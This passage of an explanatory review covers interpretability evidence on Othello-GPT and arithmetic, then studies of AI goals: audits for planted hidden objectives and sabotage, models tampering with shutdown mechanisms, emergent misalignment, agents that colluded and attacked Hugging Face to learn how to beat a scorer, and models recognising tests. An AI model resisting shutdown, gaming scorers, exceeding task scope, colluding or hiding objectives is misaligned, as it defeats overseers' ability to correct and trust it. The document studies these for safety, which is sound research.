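| Black, white or empty (nonlinear) | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% |
| Mine, yours or empty (linear) | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% |

The linear probe for black and white was 75% accurate, but a predictor that didn't use the network's activations did better, so the probe's accuracy was no evidence that the network represented a board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" achieved 92% of the possible improvement over its baseline. Garg also gave linear probes both the disc placements and the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% for "mine" and "yours" but didn't raise it for black and white.

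Garg's nonlinear probe closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, but this probably understates what the activations contain. It was trained on less data than the original probes, and Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7% would correspond to closing over 90% of the gap. The result also depends on the baseline. A predictor that uses only the square's position and the move number is right 62% of the time, and against that baseline Garg's probe closes 72% of the gap. A predictor that used a few rough rules to guess which discs had flipped would raise the baseline above 80%. That comparison would be useful because some have suggested that the network has learned only rough rules.

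The check gave mixed results for probes that read truth from language models. Marks and Tegmark (2023, cited by Garg) had trained probes on one set of true and false statements and tested them on another. Garg's floor was a classifier that learned from words and short strings of letters. Within most datasets it did little better than chance, but it reached 97 to 99% on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. High scores within those datasets therefore say little about truth. The transfers from one dataset to another are more informative:

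| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2 13B | Probe, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes found something beyond wording. In the last two rows, the probes were trained on only one kind of statement and did much worse on its opposite. The smaller model's probe got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong, so it was tracking something that, unlike truth, reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". In both successful transfers, the training set contained statements of opposite kinds, which probably helped because a feature that reverses between the two kinds cannot fit both.

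Other claims had weaker support. Chen and colleagues (2024, cited by Garg) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chat version of Llama-2. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92 to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text itself contained clues to them. As Garg points out, the probes' accuracy therefore cannot establish that the model represents its user, though it may still do so.

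How much better probes predicted location than spelling did depended on the scale of the map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024, cited by Garg) had found that probes can predict where named places are from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variance in location and the probes explained 88 to 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% in the smaller model and 36% in the larger one. Borough names and street numbers could account for the New York results.

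### How the network works out the board

The network has eight layers, and a game of Othello can have up to 60 moves, so the network cannot update the board after each move as a person can. Nanda and colleagues note that this would require a layer for every move. The network has to combine the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Empty squares are the easy case, because a square is empty until somebody plays on it. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to work out what the first layer's attention heads write when they attend to a move. This output pointed roughly opposite to the "empty" direction for the square played, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. A probe on the model's activations distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

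Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because one move can flip several discs and later moves can flip them back. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. They removed it for one disc and compared the network's predictions with a board on which that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors was 0.486 with the edit and 1.686 without it. The network therefore uses information about flips, but the experiment does not explain how it computes which discs have flipped.

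In 2024, a group of researchers suggested that the network adds up a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, instead of using a compact procedure. Singh and colleagues give the example of an early neuron that responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires by mistake and later layers have to correct the result.

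The group also saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as they would if many imperfect rules gave conflicting results. This is weak evidence, because other gradual computations could produce the same pattern. The group said it could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules.

Singh and colleagues cite later work by Maar (2025) that points to such a mixture. Maar describes circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves, and Singh and colleagues say these circuits are not rule-based. How the network tracks ownership is therefore still open. Researchers could test the heuristic account by building a network by hand from the rules found so far. If it had trouble with the same unusual positions as Othello-GPT, that would be hard to explain unless Othello-GPT relied mostly on those rules.

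### From the board to the legal moves

Most of the quantitative evidence for heuristics comes from a later step, in which the network uses the board to find legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The 2024 group found 610 neurons that each responded almost exactly when the board contained at least one arrangement from a particular set. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of relevant boards a neuron responds to with the share of its responses that are correct, and required a score above 0.99. Neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75.2% of all the arrangements at this threshold, and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

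These neurons are a real discovery, but they don't show that the network lacks a general rule, because neurons that detect particular arrangements are likely either way. Suppose the network applied one rule everywhere: look for a line of opposing discs with one of your own at the end. A transformer has no built-in way to reuse the same weights at different squares of the board, so it would still need separate neurons to apply the rule in each place.

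The ablations were also inconclusive. Removing the matching neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, while the probability of other squares changed by 0.03%. Removing them in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to make legal moves less likely. The group suggested that they help spread probability evenly over the legal moves, as training on random games requires.

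Singh and colleagues looked for the rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four questions on any path explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with the trees' predictions, but performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values.

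They also designed a more informative ablation. For each square they chose two arrangements that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons whose trees responded to one arrangement, then tested positions that contained only one of the two. If the removal damages a particular rule, the effect should appear mainly in positions where the network needs that rule, whereas general damage to the move should appear in both kinds of position.

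Outside the central 16 squares, the move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. This tenfold difference supports the rules the trees found. But the move usually kept much of its probability, and the network's accuracy barely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 had no good short rule, and some of them may need longer rules or work only in groups. The trees also received the true board as input, so they help explain how the network chooses moves but not how it reconstructs the board.

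### Does the network use the board for anything else?

If the network relied on the state of the board to predict Othello moves, we might expect the board to shape how it learns related tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with their own networks, including a 12-layer transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled lists of moves. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those lists the same answer. Its answers for different boards should often differ. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and scored both properties from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Unlike probing, this test doesn't depend on whether the network represents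 discs by colour or by owner.

After extra training, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the extra training scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not given the first transformer any tendency to learn in terms of the board.

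Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group together boards that have the same legal moves. The networks gave more similar answers to different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board, and those with the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the transformer, often got squares wrong. Yet the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had still recovered enough of the board to choose a move.

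Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar in the original Othello-GPT. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board, and it did so more often towards the end. A simpler check may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

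Vafa and colleagues' low score for distinguishing boards is compatible with a perfect board encoding. If the network stores each square along its own direction, boards that differ by a disc or two have similar activations, and a network trained on 100 examples will tend to give them the same answer. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than average, which could explain part of the result. Their other score, for identical boards, is harder to explain. A network that used only the board would have to treat identical boards alike, so this one must also have used something else about the moves, such as their order.

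Another of their tests supports the view that the network learned about the board. They trained the networks to say whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the whole board. The transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. It also did better on two other questions about the position of black's discs. Learning to predict moves clearly helped with tasks that depend on the board, even if the network did not use what it had learned about the board when it had only 100 arbitrary labels to learn from.

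These results do not contradict the probing results. Probes show that the board can be read from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues test what a network uses when it learns something new. The two sets of results also come from different networks. Running both kinds of test on one network would show whether the board still has so little influence on learning when a linear probe can read it with 99% accuracy.

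### One network with two sets of rules

Changing the rules of the game is another way to find out what the encoded board is for. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on games from two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same sequence of moves can lead to two different boards, and the network often cannot identify which version it is processing.

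The network represented the board in largely the same way for both games. Directions that Chawla and colleagues found with probes on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the board in the variant. The directions for the two games differed mainly for squares on which the games were likely to disagree. In another experiment, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares in half of the games. The directions for the two naming schemes looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way. This is evidence that the network had learned an abstract board that was not tied to particular move names.

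Where the two sets of rules disagreed, the network used a small extra circuit in layers 4 and 5. Chawla and colleagues tested this on sequences of moves legal in both games and looked at possible next moves legal in only one. Before the edit, 48% of the probability on such next moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing it in the other lowered it to 1%. The same kind of edit to a neighbouring attention head had no effect, so the result does not seem to come from disturbing layer 5 in general.

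A more distant variant showed how much the encoded board depends on training. In this game, trapped discs disappear, and many more moves are legal. Some lists of moves are legal in both games, but a random game of the variant almost never produces one longer than 12 moves. On these lists, probes for the ordinary Othello board were about 99% accurate. Probes for the variant's board were only about 67% accurate, although they had worked well on typical games of the variant. The network apparently treated these lists as ordinary Othello, which was nearly always correct, and its encoding of the variant's board degraded. Pushing an early layer towards the variant raised the accuracy of the variant's probes to 77%, so part of that board could be recovered.

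### How language models add

Researchers have also proposed three mechanisms for how a language model answers a question such as 36 + 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models represent numbers partly as angles on circles and add them by rotation, as in the clock account of modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found what Vafa and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics". Researchers at Anthropic (2025) describe parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and another that finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, one path might give a range of about 88 to 97 and the other a final 5, which leaves only 95.

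The first two accounts compete directly, because both teams studied GPT-J and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99. Anthropic studied two-digit sums in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its account could be true whichever of the other two is right about GPT-J and Pythia.

The accounts may also conflict less than their names suggest. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 5, 15 and 95 share one point, so each last digit has its own position on the circle. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 is therefore responding to one part of the circle. Researchers could call the same mechanism a heuristic if they listed neurons one at a time, or a rotation if they plotted all the activations together. The path for the last digit could also be this mechanism.

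The accounts really disagree only if they predict different results for the same intervention. One experiment could test both, using a single open model and all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The researcher would turn the ten-number circle for the first number by one step and leave everything else alone. If the model adds by rotation, the last digit of the answer should move up by one for practically every pair, so 36 + 59 should give 96 and 12 + 40 should give 53. If it relies on separate heuristics that each cover some sums, the edit should work for some groups of pairs and fail for others.

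The same edit could test whether the model computes the last digit and the rough size along parallel paths. If it does, turning the circle should change the digit without affecting the model's estimate of the size. The researcher would also need to repeat the search for circles in an untrained copy of the model, since flexible methods can find apparent algorithms in random weights. A uniform shift that appeared only in the trained model would favour rotation over a collection of unrelated rules. Many neurons could still look like heuristics individually, provided that together they carry out the rotation.

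## Has any dispute about a language model's goals been settled?

A claim about an algorithm explains how a network turns inputs into outputs, while a claim about a goal also predicts what the network will choose in situations nobody has tried. If a language model wants to avoid shutdown, for example, it should resist both during a task and after finishing it, and it should look for a new way to resist when the old one stops working. Researchers could compare the clock and pizza accounts on all 3,481 sums, but nobody can list every situation a language model might meet. Two accounts of its goal can therefore make the same predictions for every test so far and different predictions for the next one. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" predicted the same behavior until somebody moved the coin.

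Many different circuits could implement the same goal, so an investigator could be right about a model's goal without having found any circuit. Behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence in disputes about goals than it was in the dispute about modular addition.

Researchers have tried to identify goals that colleagues had planted in a model, and to explain why some models resist shutdown, why misbehaviour spreads after narrow training, and why AI agents attacked a company. Only the question about planted goals had a known answer. In the shutdown and attack cases, investigators relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, with no evidence from inside the networks.

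### A goal planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a network that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. The auditing teams didn't know what the objective was, and used methods including behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

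Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed had no access to the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the others relied heavily on samples of it. But only one team lacked the data, so its failure may have been due to its skill or its other tools instead.

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game with AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. A single investigator found the objective 13% of the time. Investigators tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had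 used the audited model while developing the investigators, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

One investigator used interpretability tools to hypothesise that its target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. That habit alone doesn't identify a goal. The model might have an isolated preference for bottled water, or it might produce whatever it expects a reward model to favour. Either would explain the habit, but only the second would lead us to expect the model to exploit the reward model's other biases too.

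### Fourteen planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each play a fictitious assistant with one of these behaviours. Half the copies learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it.

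Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder one, the model imitated answers that revealed nothing. The harsher one also penalised confessions. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of hiding it, they had 56 models. Before the training against confessing, models that had learned their behaviour from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from documents confessed on about 51%. The harsher training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

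Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another language model counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
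| The target continues an answer begun for it, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. The investigator often neglected these techniques, and it never used text continuation in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

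These tools seem to work partly by getting a model to reproduce something like its training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the milder training, while none of the tools for reading internals helped. Text continuation likewise worked best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time. Auditors in the original game could search the training data directly, whereas here the best tools recovered traces of it through the model.

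The tools that read or changed internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. With the harsher training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. Testing only on the easiest models would have made these tools look much more effective.

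Tools that read a model's internals did help in particular cases. Some models expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and the investigator succeeded on one of these only once in 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that are easier to interpret. The features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the model's answers. However, it succeeded 15 times out of 16 with either of two prompting tools, so even in this case it could find the bias without the internals.

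In another model, the features correctly pointed to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered that the model was faking its solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator does with it the tool-to-agent gap, and think it may narrow as investigators improve. Claude Haiku 4.5's weaknesses as an investigator may therefore explain the internal tools' poor results as much as the tools' own weaknesses do.

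The success rates are also generous, since an auditor who makes ten guesses and gets one right still has nine false suspicions to deal with. Most of the planted behaviours, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, are habits rather than goals in any demanding sense. A few come closer to goals, such as secretly wanting the user to become attached. Even for these, a guess counted as correct if it described the behaviour, whether or not it would have predicted what the model does in new situations.

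Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, planted something more like a goal. They trained models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is a good result, but the test was small and fairly easy. Behaviour can be much less informative when models conceal what they are doing. Taylor and colleagues (2025, as Sheshadri and colleagues report) found that auditors who could only talk to models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

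### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered with the shutdown mechanism and went on working.

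A model might resist because it values its own survival. It might also have two instructions that conflict, one to solve the problems and one to accept the shutdown, and no clear indication of which comes first. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team tested these accounts by changing the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of a similar environment:

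| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Explicit statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted Gemini as complying only if its next action was to ask for another problem, whereas Palisade recorded only successful sabotage. Saving its work or reading a file was therefore a failure by Google DeepMind's measure, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. But some of the remaining failures after the warning were clearly attempts at resistance, such as renaming the shutdown file.

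The last two versions are the most informative. A model that valued survival for its own sake should resist more when it learns that the developers will wipe it, and should have no reason to stop resisting once its task is done. Gemini complied every time in both. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs, so Gemini's true rate is probably below 0.3%, at least with these exact instructions.

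Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. Whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its task, or at least to keep its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, so these runs are weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

The researchers' rewording changed the priority of the instructions, but it also added an instruction to keep asking for problems. They added this because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently taking inaction to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from explaining what compliance meant.

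Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. The strongest prompt quoted in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. The team took this as a further sign that models are very sensitive to wording, which makes a strong and robust drive to survive unlikely. That seems right, but the result also counts against the simplest version of the ambiguity account, because it is hard to see what remains ambiguous about the priority of an instruction that overrides literally any other.

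*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* adds a result that neither account predicts. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post offered a third account, arguing that a model may resist shutdown because staying on helps it finish its task, and that an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning without removing it. On this view the model has recognised that shutdown would interfere with what it is trying to do, rather than being confused, and a more capable model might reach the same conclusion about many other goals. A defender of the post replied that reasoning this way about one task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiments give no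 evidence of the general tendency. The commenter answered that both are the same reasoning, applied more or less widely.

Results from the reworded prompts can't distinguish confusion from this third account, because both predict resistance when the priority is unclear and compliance when it is clear. Adding a line to the original message saying that another model would take over and finish the remaining problems might separate them. A model that resists only to get the problems solved would then have no reason to resist. A model that is unsure which of its instructions comes first would still be unsure, and one that resists in order to survive would still have a reason to resist.

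Palisade's position is close to Google DeepMind's. The title of its paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and the abstract describes models that subvert the shutdown to complete them. Researchers still dispute how far the finding extends. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also argues that the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models might mostly be evidence against widespread resistance.

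The experiments show that a strong drive to survive does not explain what these models did in this environment. They do not rule out a mild preference for survival, which Google DeepMind thinks the environment is too noisy to measure. An interpretability team reached this result without examining the models' activations.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code might start giving harmful advice about subjects unrelated to code.

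OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the model has internal features corresponding to personas, or kinds of character, and that narrow training strengthens a bad one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue instead that misbehaving in general is easier for the model to learn than misbehaving only on the narrow task.

These accounts answer different questions, so as they stand they don't conflict. The persona account describes what produces the behaviour in the finished model, and the other explains why training produced that model. The efficiency account of grokking likewise explained why training favours a general circuit, but not how the circuit works. Both accounts of emergent misalignment could be true if the general solution is easy because it strengthens an existing persona.

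The two accounts would conflict if only one of them required the persona features for broad misbehaviour. Researchers could test whether the features are necessary by suppressing them throughout the narrow training. If the model then learned only the narrow task, the persona would be the easy general solution, but if it still misbehaved broadly, there must be another general solution. Turning a feature up in the trained model and seeing more misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because the change may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, as patching did in GPT-2.

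The accounts also differ in how much they imply about goals. If narrow training brings out a character, the model's choices in new situations should fit together as that character's choices would, whereas a general tendency to give harmful answers need not produce choices that fit together. A test of this would measure whether the misbehaviour is consistent across situations, rather than how much of it there is.

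Betley and colleagues' work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, but peer review of the effect does not favour either explanation. In AuditBench, also from 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, so its effects may be easier to find than those of a problem that develops gradually during ordinary training. A clear persona feature in a narrowly trained model would therefore not show that a frontier model's undesired tendencies have an equally clear one. The dispute is best treated as open, though the two explanations will probably be combined.

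### The motive behind an attack

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The people who made the test estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to do this way, which they had not intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get past it, rather than to find solutions to their tasks.

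The best evidence for this is that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so a stolen answer was nearly useless to them, while information about the scorer was valuable. Many agents were also very confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. It is hard to explain why they didn't if they wanted only the answers.

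METR also looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It had other AI agents label the motives in each record, with as many labels as applied:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
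| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly separate the two accounts, because the top two were applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 agents had both. The comparison depends on a further judgement about each agent's primary motive, which was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. If the labelling agents wrongly assigned 15 of the 100 to the scorer instead of to solutions or records, the two motives would be about equally common. There could also be errors in the other direction, since METR notes that many agents may have wanted records of other attempts for reasons other than finding a solution, such as seeing how the scorer had treated those attempts.

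METR says it did not have time to inspect these labels carefully and calls its answers preliminary. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident and ran about 5% of the agents. METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied but could not rule this out.

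The investigators had stronger evidence against confusion, the explanation that had been well supported in the shutdown experiments. The agents had been told that only the intended flaw counted. In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 records, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

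It is less clear whether each agent was pursuing its own score or the success of the group. Agents shared discoveries freely, and some ran experiments for the others that were likely to ruin their own tasks. But several of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalize. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An agent giving up good prospects to help the others would be much stronger evidence of concern for the group.

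The whole inference comes from records of what the agents did and wrote. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, and restricted access to it. METR therefore could not question the model, examine its activations or run it again under different conditions. The obvious experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, they should then submit the answer they have and stop.

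## Which of these kinds of evidence can be had for a frontier model?

METR could not re-examine the model behind the attack, but OpenAI's staff could still have rerun it, read its activations or compared it with earlier checkpoints. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually decides what evidence others can collect. Any customer can try unusual inputs, but weight-level analysis and interventions need the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their leading models. Training evidence needs checkpoints and data as well. Even full access isn't always enough, because some of the methods have never worked on anything close to a frontier model.

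### What thousands of clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails each independent test with probability p. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 300 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

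The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model released that September, describes a simulated research task in which Astra could falsify data labels. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran the task 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra never falsified any labels, which bounds the rate at 0.015%. In 10,000 runs with the baseline prompt, it did so 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times the bound. The two sets of runs differed much less than a test differs from real use.

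Two further quantities matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, that it suspects nothing in a share u of the tests, and that the monitor catches a share s of the failures. If nobody sees a failure, the bound on the failure rate in unsuspected situations becomes

3 / (n · u · s)

With 10,000 tests and both shares at one half, the bound is 0.12% instead of 0.03%. If the model recognises every test, u is zero and there is no bound.

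Some of the situations that matter most are hard to stage. A model that would resist oversight only when it had a real chance of success might not reveal this unless it had real power over real systems, which no responsible tester will give it. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a simulation to test whether Astra would attack outside targets while attempting difficult cybersecurity tasks. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside its task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs.

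The drop resembles the one Google DeepMind found when it clarified its shutdown instructions, so ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 60 runs are weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their tasks. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

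### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator with interpretability tools examines each test record, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of awareness seem connected to a concrete choice the model made.

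The table also includes figures from an OpenAI study of six models, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's programming tool.

| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
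| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex work | 9.6% |
| Six OpenAI models | A test of respecting warnings | 57.0–83.7% |
| Six OpenAI models | Comparable real Codex work | 4.6–23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits, internal measure | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits, internal measure | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits, internal measure | 36% |
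| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits, internal measure | 43% |

The settings differ too much to rank the companies, but within each setting newer models generally show more awareness. The trend continued after Astra. OpenAI's next card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

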